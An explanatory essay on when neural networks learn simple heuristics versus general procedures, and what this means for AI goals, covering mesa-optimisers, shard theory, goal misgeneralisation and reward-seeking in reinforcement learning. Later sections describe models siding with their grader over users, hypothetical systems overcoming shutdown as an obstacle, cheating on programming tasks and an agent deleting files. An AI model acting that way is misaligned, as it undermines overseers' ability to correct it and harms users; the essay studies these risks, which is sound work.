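A transformer can also carry out several steps in one pass. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin was also active, so here too a general procedure worked alongside a shortcut.

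The number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass. Writing removes this limit, because the model can read its earlier results and continue from there. Take 478 + 356. A model that answers at once has to combine many approximate rules, like those in Llama's arithmetic neurons. A model that writes out the column method needs only three easy steps:

1. 8 + 6 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
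2. 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
3. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834.

Each step could come from a small table of memorised sums, but together the steps form an exact method that works for numbers of any length, provided the model keeps track of its position and has enough room to write. As in Sokoban, repeating simple operations produces a general procedure, with the text serving as memory.

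Written steps can also form a search, in which a model tries one approach, detects that it fails and tries another. Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban network revises its plans with the self-correction that appeared in DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason largely by reinforcement learning. Sandmann and colleagues draw a parallel with Leela. A reasoning model proposes which line of thought to pursue, much as Leela's network proposes moves to its search program, and training then strengthens the lines that led to correct answers. If the parallel holds, a learned preference could also override correct written reasoning, but nobody has yet shown whether this happens in mathematics.

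Long chains of steps only work if each step is very reliable. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake is fatal, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. If the model also catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the figure rises to 90 per cent, so checking can matter more than making each step cleverer. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof shows that relying on "heuristics" does not imply a low ceiling on ability, though it does not reveal how the model got there.

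A model's written reasoning also does not always reveal the procedure it used. For example, Claude gave a wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59. It gave this explanation after the answer, so the answer could not have depended on the explanation. When the reasoning comes first, researchers can change an intermediate result in the text, such as replacing a carried 1 with a 2, and see whether the final answer changes to match. If it does, the written steps are part of the procedure.

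## What decides between simple rules and general procedures

Training can leave a network with memorised answers, a collection of rough rules, or an exact method, such as using rotations to do modular addition. The five views predict different results partly because they assume that different processes select the outcome. They disagree on whether "simple" means short or quick, whether a process has to penalise complexity, what ordinary training favours without such a penalty, and how much the variety of the training matters.

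### Short procedures and quick procedures

On the first view, heuristics should emerge wherever complexity is penalised. But the result can depend on the kind of penalty. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, a penalty on description length can favour a search program over a list of turns, while a penalty on running time can favour the list. The result also depends on how many mazes there are.

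Suppose that a list of turns takes 100 bits to write down and 50 steps to follow, while a program that can search any maze takes 2,000 bits and an average of 10,000 steps. The selecting process minimises

description length + *μ* × steps per maze,

where *μ* is the price of one step in bits. Leaving aside the bits needed to recognise each maze, the result is:

| Mazes in training | Bits for all the lists | Bits for the search program | Search wins if one step costs less than |
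|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Never wins |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.80 bits |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 9.8 bits |

Each new maze requires another list but no change to the search program, so a greater variety of mazes favours search. With a larger penalty per step, it takes more mazes before search becomes the better option.

Ordinary training penalises length and time only indirectly. Weight decay acts somewhat like a penalty on length, and in modular addition it favoured the general method. Time mostly acts as a limit, since a transformer can use a slow procedure without penalty unless it needs more steps in a row than there are layers. This may be why most of the evidence for bags of heuristics comes from answers given in one pass, while the clearest evidence of planning comes from a Sokoban network that runs its layers repeatedly. The comparison is loose, since the tasks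 also differ and Leela does some look-ahead within 15 layers.

The length of a procedure also depends on the machine that runs it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, worked this out for neural networks. They divide a network into modules, let each module learn one step of a procedure, and measure how well the two fit by

number of modules × number of examples needed to learn the hardest step.

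A graph neural network is a good fit for the Bellman–Ford algorithm. It works in several rounds, so its modules only have to learn how to update one estimate of distance. An ordinary network that receives the whole graph at once has to learn the entire loop. When the task is to compute a sum over all pairs of objects, the theoretical bound on the number of training examples is larger for the ordinary network by a factor that grows with the square of the number of objects.

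Xu and colleagues tuned every network until it solved all its training problems, so any differences appeared only on new ones. On a task that required finding the shortest path, only graph networks with enough rounds of message passing did well. Even these failed on an NP-hard problem, deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to zero, but a network built around exhaustive search succeeded. A network's design can therefore make a general procedure easy or very hard to learn.

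Their proof assumes that training supplies the right answer for every intermediate step, which it normally doesn't. Saldyt and Kambhampati's graph networks showed that a network can be highly accurate without running the intended algorithm.

A cleaner test could use the Sokoban network, because researchers can read its plans. They could train copies on the same puzzles, penalise each copy by a different amount for every extra run through its layers, and separately vary the weight decay. If the distinction between short and quick procedures matters as much as the maze suggests, a high penalty should produce networks that rely on ready-made responses and fail on unfamiliar walls. Stronger weight decay should make the general route-finding method appear after training on fewer puzzles.

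### Whether a price on complexity is necessary

On the first view, heuristics emerge only when complexity is penalised. In support, Binz and colleagues' networks kept to heuristics only under such a penalty. The second view holds that scarce data can be enough, and is supported by Kvam and colleagues' agents, which evolved small brains although their score included no penalty for complexity. The third view holds that optimising for accuracy alone never leads all the way to a heuristic. Parpart and colleagues' tests support this view, because the most accurate priors stopped short of the heuristic.

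These results conflict less than they seem to. With little data, a simple rule can be the best a learner has found so far. The learner will keep using it only if complexity is penalised, or if the environment is so easy that a more complex procedure would do no better.

Ordinary training may even behave as if it included a price that fades with experience. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives this for reinforcement learning from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. In the original theory, which concerns prediction, the best-supported solution after *n* examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

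*n* × error + *λ* log *n*.

The number *λ*, called the learning coefficient, reflects how exactly the weights have to be set for the solution to work. A simple solution tolerates many small changes and has a low *λ*. The error term grows in proportion to *n* and the other term only with its logarithm, so accuracy eventually outweighs simplicity. Here is an invented example with two solutions:

| Examples | Simple solution (error 0.10, *λ* = 5) | Complex solution (error 0.02, *λ* = 20) |
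|---|---|---|
| 100 | **33** | 94 |
| 1,000 | **135** | 158 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | **384** |

In reinforcement learning, error is replaced by regret, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of the best possible. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a gridworld, a small simulated environment made of squares, regret fell in sudden steps while the learning coefficient rose in matching steps. One gridworld is a modest test, and the theory describes an ideal statistical learner, whereas real training follows a single path of small adjustments. But if the theory holds more widely, short training would produce heuristics, and a penalty on complexity would be needed only to keep them as training continues.

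Rerunning the artificial evolution with different mutation rates would help show whether Kvam and colleagues' agents faced a hidden penalty for larger brains. If they did, a higher rate should leave brains smaller even after evolution has settled, not just shrink them sooner.

### Random weights and simple functions

Another argument is that simplicity is built into neural networks before training starts. It can be checked by hand for a single neuron with two cues, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either +1 or −1. The neuron answers "yes" if *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is positive. Two cues have four possible combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign answers to them. If *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ come at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron produces these functions:

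| Function | Number of such functions | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer whatever the cues | 2 | 10.8% |
| Follows or reverses one cue and ignores the other | 4 | 10.8% |
| Treats one combination differently from the other three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the cues agree | 2 | 0% |

The six functions that use at most one cue account for 65 per cent of random weights. If all functions were equally likely, these six would account for 37.5 per cent (6.25 per cent each).

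In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied the same effect in larger networks. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are 128 combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 followed by 38 zeros. Yet when they drew weights at random, some functions came up again and again, and these were functions whose list of answers a compression program could shorten a great deal. They argued that the probability of a function *f* obeys, approximately,

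*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is its description length and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network. If *a* is 1, ten extra bits lower the ceiling by a factor of about a thousand.

This matters for trained networks only if training tends to find, among the functions that fit the data, those produced by the largest share of possible weights. In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each function, and found that this closely matched how often ordinary training produced it. In 2025 they varied the bias towards simple functions, using a type of network that loses this bias when its initial weights are large. With large initial weights, the networks could still fit their training data, but they predicted unseen cases of simple patterns poorly. Because the researchers changed the bias and the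 predictions changed with it, this is better evidence than a correlation.

Damien Teney and colleagues objected in 2024 that the bias towards simple functions depends on a network's components, such as the function that turns negative totals into zero. Other components make random networks lean towards complex functions. So the argument explains the networks people usually build, but not neural networks in general.

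The formula also gives only an upper limit on how common a function is, so a function can be easy to describe and still be rare. One example is "yes if the cues agree", which the neuron above cannot produce at all. A compressible list of answers is also weak evidence about the process that produced it. The bias could therefore favour a heuristic on one problem and a general method on another, whichever is easier for the network to express. To connect the bias to the five views, researchers would have to train networks with different components on the same arithmetic or planning task and then look inside them. If networks with a stronger bias towards simple functions learned exact methods instead of bags of rules, the fifth view would gain the most support.

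### Learning the rule before the exceptions

People and networks both tend to learn simple rules first, and the order of their training affects whether they go on to learn more complex ones. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. There were eight kinds of bug, which differed in body pattern, antennae and wings. People could sort six of the eight kinds correctly using one feature, such as the wings, but they had to combine features to recognise the two exceptions.

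Each person saw 240 bugs with feedback, in five blocks, and then took a test. One group saw a constant proportion of exceptions. In another, the proportion rose from none in the first block to half in the last, and in a third it fell from half to none. The total number of each kind of bug was the same for every group. The researchers also trained 207 small networks, each on the exact sequence one person had seen, and worked out which strategy best explained each learner's test answers.

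| Exceptions during training | People using only the rule | People using rule and exceptions | Networks using only the rule | Networks using rule and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 22% | 65% | 19% | 51% |
| Constant | 30% | 44% | 40% | 41% |
| Decreasing | 57% | 19% | 58% | 29% |

With the constant mixture, people at first got the exceptions right only 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing and is what the one-feature rule would cause. By the third block, 48 per cent of them were using the rule alone and 25 per cent had the full solution.

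Rubruck and colleagues attribute the effect of order to how networks learn when their weights start small. These networks first learn whatever explains most of the data. Their activity for other features then shrinks to almost nothing, which also makes the adjustments that could revive those features tiny. When exceptions arrive late, the network has to recover those features. In support of this, people and networks that had previously learned a related simple task benefited more from the increasing order.

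Recency probably also contributes, because the group that saw exceptions increase had just practised on a block that was half exceptions, while the group that saw them decrease had just practised on a block with none. The researchers also tuned the networks' learning rate and noise to match people's average accuracy, so some of the resemblance to people comes from the fitting. Still, gradually increasing the exceptions improved the networks' performance on exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings tested. A simple rule can therefore persist because of how learning proceeds, even when complexity isn't penalised and there is plenty of evidence against the rule.

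### Shortcuts

When a simple rule works in training but fails elsewhere, computer scientists call it a shortcut. A network trained on photographs may identify cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach. Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave many examples in 2020 under the name "shortcut learning". In the second view's terms, a shortcut is a heuristic that fits the training environment but not the one where people use the network.

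Harshay Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that neural networks can rely on one cue and ignore another that is equally predictive. They trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks relied on the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs between images barely changed accuracy, whereas shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

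The network seems to decide on one reason, as take-the-best does, but it chose the cue that was easier to learn rather than choosing by validity. Both cues had a validity of 1. The third view would predict that a good learner uses both, since one can fill in when the other is missing. Training did not reward this because neither cue was ever missing.

The effect also appears in reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in over 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. Salient features, the ones that stand out most, drove the agents' behaviour in these new environments.

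An experiment could separate a cue's ease from its validity by making an easy cue right 90 per cent of the time and a difficult cue always right. If networks eventually switch to the difficult cue, they rely on the simple rule only until its errors make switching worthwhile. If they keep the easy cue and memorise the exceptions, they have learned a bag of heuristics. Varying the easy cue's accuracy would show how many errors it must cause before a network switches.

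### How many tasks a network needs

Variety in the training data may matter more than its quantity. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using transformers that learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, as language models do with examples in a prompt. Each task was a hidden weighted sum of eight numbers. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and a noisy total, and predicted each total from the examples before it.

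The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks, ranging from a few to about a million, and always trained on fresh examples of them. A transformer could do this in two ways:

- **Memorising.** Store the weights of every training task, check which ones fit the examples so far, and average their predictions accordingly. No method does better on the training tasks.
- **Generalising.** Estimate the weights from the examples by ridge regression. This is the best method for new tasks.

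With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. With more, it gradually moved towards ridge regression. To find where the change became decisive, Raventós and colleagues trained the transformer for longer on the same tasks. The extra training moved it away from ridge regression when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and closer when there were 32,768 or more. With 32,768 or more, it also solved new tasks about as well as the best possible method.

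A set of 32,768 tasks is tiny compared with all possible tasks, and the standard training run still included about 3,900 sequences for each. Even then, the memorising method would have scored better in training. Raventós and colleagues also considered whether the transformer was remembering the tasks imprecisely, but a memorising method with the best possible amount of blurring still did worse on new tasks than the transformer.

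Several other things shifted the threshold:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tasks with 8, 16 or 32 weights | About 16,000, 33,000 or 66,000 tasks |
| Smaller transformer | Between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks |
| More layers or wider layers in the smaller transformer | Higher |
| Stronger weight decay | Lower, but with less accurate predictions |

The pattern fits a trade-off between accuracy and description length. A list of tasks gets longer with every task, while the description of ridge regression stays the same length, and weight decay penalises long descriptions. A larger network can hold a longer list. The threshold only doubled when the number of weights doubled, although the number of tasks needed to cover every possibility grows exponentially.

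Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a theory and tested it on three kinds of problem. One involves drawing coloured balls from urns. Suppose that a network trained on only two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and the other with 10 per cent. It now sees six red balls in ten draws:

| Method | Predicted chance that the next ball is red |
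|---|---|
| Memorising: this is almost certainly the urn with 90 per cent | 89% |
| Generalising: count the balls, adding one of each colour | (6 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 58% |

The more sensible answer is 58 per cent if the urn is new, but the memorising method is right if the urn is one of the two from training.

In the theory, a trained network mixes the two methods, weighting each by how well it has predicted the training data and how complex it is. After Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three numbers, the theory predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they had not used for the fit, without using the networks' internal weights. This is an impressive description of the networks' behaviour, but it does not establish that they contain two separate procedures.

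The theory also explains why longer training can undo generalisation. With a moderate number of tasks, the transformers first behaved like the generalising method and later like the memorising one. The generalising method dominates early because it is simpler, but the memorising method predicts the training data slightly better, and this advantage adds up over training until it outweighs the extra complexity. The time this takes grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

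The order was reversed in modular addition, but the two results are compatible. Both methods solved all the training problems there, so memorising had no lasting advantage. With urns or weighted sums, knowing the training tasks improves predictions on them. Long training therefore favours a general procedure when it performs as well as memorisation on the training data, but can favour memorisation when it performs worse.

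It is less clear what happens when the number of training tasks is above Raventós and colleagues' threshold. When they trained smaller transformers for four times as long, the threshold did not move, which they take as a sign of a real change in how the networks learn. On Wurgaft and colleagues' account, memorisation could still return much later in training. Training for far longer with numbers of tasks just above the threshold would show whether it does.

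Neither method is a heuristic in the psychologists' sense. Ridge regression weighs all the evidence, as the best learner should according to the third view, and the memorising method uses everything it has stored. The experiments show that variety favours general procedures over stored answers, but not that it eliminates simple rules, because the weighted sums had no good simple rule to find.

### Varied reinforcement learning

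In reinforcement learning, varied training environments could favour reward-seeking, a general strategy in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that. A model could instead learn local rules that each suit one environment, such as running the tests before submitting a program. It can earn full reward with such rules without ever considering the grader.

A blog post, *Physics of RL*, compares the two in a simple mathematical model. Every attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the grader or does not. The model then follows five assumptions:

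1. Each kind of reasoning has its own level of skill in each environment.
2. The kind that earns more reward becomes more common.
3. Each skill improves with use, so the more common kind also gets more practice.
4. Improvement in one environment partly carries over to others, especially similar ones.
5. Both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score.

In a single environment, reward-seeking wins out over local skills if it starts with a large enough advantage in skill or improves much faster. Adding environments increases the amount that carries over between them. In simulations where reward-seeking initially earned more on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills, it won once there were enough environments. It needed more environments when it was rarer at the start.

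The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. Commenters pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments without being reward-seeking, and that thinking about the specific task may make good strategies easier to discover. The model also doesn't penalize complexity or time. A penalty on long written reasoning, for example, could disfavor thinking about the grader.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research try to replace such verbal arguments with measurements. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they tested it in several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same total computation favours strategies that work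 across environments, such as reward-seeking.

Holding computation equal matters because adding environments then leaves less practice in each. In a simplified illustration, which is not the framework's own model, a run consists of 10,000 attempts. A local rule succeeds *n*/(*n* + 100) of the time after *n* attempts in its own environment, while a general strategy succeeds *T*/(*T* + 2,000) of the time after *T* attempts across all environments.

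| Environments | Attempts in each | Local rules | General strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 20 | 500 | 83% | 83% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 83% |

The general strategy is twenty times harder to learn than a local rule, but it gets practice in every environment, so it comes out ahead when there are more than 20. The crossover stays at 20 if the run is ten times longer, because the general strategy also improves with the extra practice, to 98 per cent. If it did not improve, the local rules would stay ahead up to 200 environments, where each would have had as much practice as it got with 20 in the shorter run.

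The evidence from real models covers the amount of reinforcement learning but not its variety. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or some other authority wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

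A direct test would train copies of one model with the same total number of attempts, spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 environments. Some of the final test environments would have to reward something other than the stated task, because otherwise a model that had become generally competent would look the same as one that had learned to do whatever its grader rewards.

### Conditions and outcomes

| Condition | Procedure it favours | Status |
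|---|---|---|
| Price on description length, and a simple rule that is nearly as accurate | Heuristic | Tested in small networks by Binz and colleagues |
| Price on description length, and many different cases | General procedure | Tested with weight decay in modular addition and by Raventós and colleagues |
| Price on running time, or few layers | Stored answers or many rules in parallel | Hypothesis with indirect support |
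| Few, noisy examples | Heuristic, or a weighted sum with a suitable prior | Tested on 20 small datasets |
| Easy environment with clear signals | Small, heuristic-like procedure | Tested in artificial evolution |
| Short training | Simple rule that covers most cases | Tested in people and small networks by Rubruck and colleagues |
| An easy cue and a difficult one, equally valid | Easy cue alone | Tested in image networks |
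| Few training tasks | Memorised tasks | Tested in small transformers |
| Many training tasks | General procedure | Tested in small transformers |
| Moderate number of tasks and very long training | General procedure first, memorised tasks later | Tested by Wurgaft and colleagues |
| More varied reinforcement learning with equal computation | Strategy that works across environments, possibly reward-seeking | Predicted by Apollo Research; simulated in *Physics of RL* |

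## What the answer implies for the goals and failures of AI systems

Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people now use contraception. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, explained such cases with an idea from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to the scarcest foods. The same taste now leads them to ice cream, because it responds to sugar and fat whether or not eating them helps people leave more descendants.

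In this example, evolution is the selecting process, fitness is its score, and the taste is part of the learned procedure. The score shaped the procedure without becoming part of it. If machine training works the same way, knowing what developers rewarded is not enough to predict what a model will do in situations that never came up in training.

A list of the things people like predicts much more than the claim, which some people make, that organisms do maximise fitness but with expectations suited to an older world. That claim can be made to fit any behaviour, including a deliberate decision to have no children.

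An agent that carries out adaptations can also have goals. Someone who likes chocolate can find a shop in an unfamiliar city and come back the next day if it is closed. The liking and the ability to plan are both adaptations, but the trip itself is new. It therefore matters whether training gives an AI system this ability to search for ways to reach an outcome, and which outcome it pursues.

### Search or finely tuned heuristics

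Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. They give several reasons why training might produce heuristics instead. Developers usually use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, so it makes sense to do most of the optimisation during training. Heuristics are also enough for some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, where a few rules produce perfect play. Training might also never reach a search procedure, because a partly formed one may not improve performance.

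Their main reason to expect search is variety, and they support it with a simple model. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend. Building a procedure that can do *x* bits of search each time it runs takes *f*(*x*) of them. The rest goes into tuning ready-made responses for *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Every situation then benefits from

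(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and training should settle on the *x* that makes this total largest. With the invented values *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the results are:

| Situations | Bits of search | Bits of tuning for each situation | Total | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

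Search hardly helps with ten situations. With 100, building the search procedure takes the whole budget. The maze calculation gave a similar result, but it measured the bits needed to write a procedure down, whereas this one measures the effort of finding it. Both calculations exaggerate the advantage of search, because real situations have a lot in common and a good heuristic often works in many of them.

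Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour search too, because it lets a system continue a calculation from one step to the next. A model might also learn to plan by predicting what people do or write. It may need to represent how people plan, and it could use the same machinery to plan for itself. This remains a conjecture, but it applies to every language model.

Evidence since 2019 fits parts of this account. The Sokoban network has a memory and learned to plan. Training probably got past the problem of half-built search because extending a path by only two or three squares already helps on easy levels. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that a built-in search program might reduce a network's need to learn its own. Leela's network learned to search anyway, perhaps because it learned by imitating searches.

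It is less certain that any of these networks is an optimiser in the full sense. The Sokoban network looks for routes, but an optimiser must also have an explicit objective, and researchers have found no sign that the network represents even the length of a route. Researchers have much better evidence of look-ahead in trained networks than of a goal that the look-ahead serves.

### Goals as stored shortcuts

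If a system does search, it may still search for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching the door of a maze, in a training environment where every door is red. After training, it enters a maze with blue doors and several red objects. It might go to the door or to something red, because both goals earned full reward in training and so the reward gave no basis for learning one rather than the other.

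The substitute goal also takes less calculation to pursue, which is a reason to expect it. If children cared only about passing on their genes, a child could learn not to stub a toe only by working out that an injured toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Children don't need this calculation because evolution made pain unpleasant in itself. Hubinger and colleagues call this a form of pre-computation, in which the selecting process identifies what usually leads to a high score and the agent simply pursues that.

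A goal of this kind is a heuristic. It ignores most of the information about what training rewarded, and it works as long as the world keeps its usual structure. The agent may then plan very skilfully to satisfy it. Simple rules and search are therefore compatible, because a simple rule can set the search's goal.

Penalising a system's running time can make training less likely to produce a searching system. If one emerges anyway, the same penalty favours goals that are quick to evaluate, and these are more likely to be crude substitutes for the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call the penalty a double-edged sword.

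A mistaken belief can also hide a wrong goal. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence cleans well as long as it believes that it destroys the dirt it removes. Once it learns that the dirt only moves elsewhere, it no longer has a reason to clean, so its behaviour gets worse because its understanding has improved.

### The case for many motives

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner doubt that training leaves a system with a single goal. Their shard theory began as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. These thoughts then influence similar decisions later. Pope and Turner call such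 an influence a shard, and each shard is active only in some contexts.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) applies this reasoning to machines. If developers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, the reward strengthens the routines that were running at the time, which recognise rubbish, move towards it and put it away. None of these routines has to represent the reward. Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal above everything else.

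The best argument for this view comes from how training works. Each update changes the weights that contributed to the network's behaviour in a particular situation. A habit that succeeds in kitchens therefore gets stronger in kitchens, and whether it also appears in a garage depends on how similarly the network represents the two. A single goal for all situations would have to outperform many habits that each already work well where they apply.

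Leela fits this picture to some extent, since its preference for safety can override a winning sacrifice that look-ahead has found. People fit it too, since most care about several things and behave differently at work and at home. On this view, a model could cheat in programming tasks and be honest in conversation without pretending in either case, so good behaviour in one setting would be weak evidence of how it behaves in another.

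Shard theory is hard to test until someone specifies what counts as one shard. Without that, a researcher can explain any inconsistency by adding another shard and any consistency by merging two.

### The argument from consequences

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts from what a system can do rather than how training shaped it. He says a system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This implies nothing about feelings or internal structure. An ordinary blender does not want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would reasonably start to describe it as having a goal.

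According to Soares, long and difficult tasks require a system to pursue the same aim throughout, because the world keeps producing surprises and a system that changes direction at each one will not reach any particular goal. A planner cannot prepare for every surprise in advance. In a project with 20 steps, each with three possible outcomes, a complete plan would need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, final branches. A system that looks at each result before choosing the next step makes only 20 choices, but all of them have to serve the same aim.

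Soares adds that a system's aim may not be the one its developers trained it for. Humans seemed to be pursuing reproduction until they invented birth control. A system could likewise pursue a messy mix of things that were only correlated with reward during training.

The argument's strength is that it does not depend on whether the system consists of heuristics. Its weak point is the step from persistence to a goal of the system's own. Critics point out that a language model can also pursue an aim written in its prompt. It may repeatedly answer the question "What should I do next to achieve X?", adapting to every obstacle, and then do the same for Y when a user changes the prompt. The model and its instructions together want X in Soares's sense, but people can still control what the model works towards. Arguments about AI systems that resist correction depend on an aim that survives a change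 of instructions.

Critics also say that developers need not train on distant outcomes, and could instead ask people to judge each hour of a six-month project by how sensible the work looks. This would make a system less likely to develop a private long-term aim, but it might instead produce one that tries to look sensible to whoever is judging.

In 2023 Soares pointed out that AI was poor at long tasks and did not seem to want much. As of late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work around obstacles along the way, as the argument predicts. But people usually give them the goal, so finishing the task does not show whether they have other goals.

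Most of this is compatible with shard theory. A person with many conflicting motives can still write a book, provided that one motive, or an agreement among several, guides their behaviour for long enough. The disagreement is about how training on long tasks changes the motives. If it merges them into one stable aim, Soares's conclusion holds for the system as a whole. If it only teaches the system to stick to whatever aim is currently active, the system can be very capable and still have no overall goal. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by changing the instructions halfway through a long project and measuring how much of the later work still serves the old aim, or an aim that nobody gave.

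### Simple parts and purposeful behaviour

A model that is "just a bag of heuristics" may still have goals, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. A ring of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9, illustrates this. The target is square 0, which always displays a zero. Every other square repeatedly updates its display to one more than the lower of the numbers displayed by its two neighbours. An agent on the ring always steps to the neighbour displaying the lower number.

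The agent is on square 3. Square 2 displays a 2 and square 4 displays a 4, so the agent would move to square 2. Before it moves, someone blocks square 1. After some rounds of updating, square 2 displays an 8 and square 4 a 6, so the agent moves to square 4 instead and takes the long way to the target. Each square follows one trivial rule that uses only its neighbours, and no part of the system compares two routes. Yet the agent takes the shortest open route from every starting point and finds a new one when its route is blocked.

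The Sokoban network shows that a learned system can plan using simple local rules, which extend its plans one square at a time. A description of a system's parts is therefore not enough to predict what the whole system will do. The heuristics hypothesis doesn't rule out goals either, because its loosest form covers every possible computation.

The opposite inference, from goal-directed behaviour to internal search, fails as well. A table of perfect moves for tic-tac-toe never loses, whatever its opponent does, so in the behaviourist sense it has the goal of not losing. But all the search took place when someone compiled the table. The table has no moves for a board with a fourth row, whereas a program that searches could adapt if it were given the new rules.

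An agent's components affect how far its purposeful behaviour extends. The Sokoban network, for example, stops behaving like a planner when a route is too long for its signals. An agent made of heuristics may therefore pursue a goal skilfully within a certain range and fail outside it. Knowing that the agent consists of heuristics is not enough to determine that range.

### A misapplied rule and a wrong goal

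CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then put the coin elsewhere. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it usually ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its developers did not intend.

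The experiment became a standard example of an AI system with the wrong goal, but the same run also fits a shortcut of the kind that image networks learn. The agent may have had a rule to keep moving right and jump when something is in the way. Alternatively, it may have been looking for a route to the end of the level. Moving the coin cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the agent will run past it. Other changes to the level could:

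| Change to the level | Rule: keep moving right | Search for a route to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin halfway along | Runs past the coin | Runs past the coin |
| Dead end on the right, with a detour that begins on the left | Stays at the dead end | Goes back and takes the detour |
| Mirror image, with the end on the left | Runs the wrong way | Goes left |

An agent that misapplies a rule does not adjust to what happens next, so a person can stop it by blocking its way. The failure is also fairly easy to reproduce, because the same cue triggers it each time. An agent that searches for a route to its goal will try another when one is blocked, so if the goal is wrong, greater competence makes the outcome worse. Soares's main worry is that an attempt to switch a system off is also an obstacle, so a system that is good at overcoming obstacles may overcome that one as well.

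Misapplied rules can still do harm. A software agent that habitually deletes any file blocking its progress could destroy years of records without having any goal beyond the next step. If thousands of copies have the same habit, they may all fail on the same day. The important difference between failures is how they respond to correction, which is hard to judge from the amount of damage they cause.

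Many real failures will combine a simple heuristic with more complex processing, like Leela's discarded sacrifices. The agent that goes to red objects instead of doors could be using a crude colour cue to choose its target and careful planning to reach it. Someone who observes only the result cannot tell which part went wrong.

### What o3 did when it learned something new about its grader

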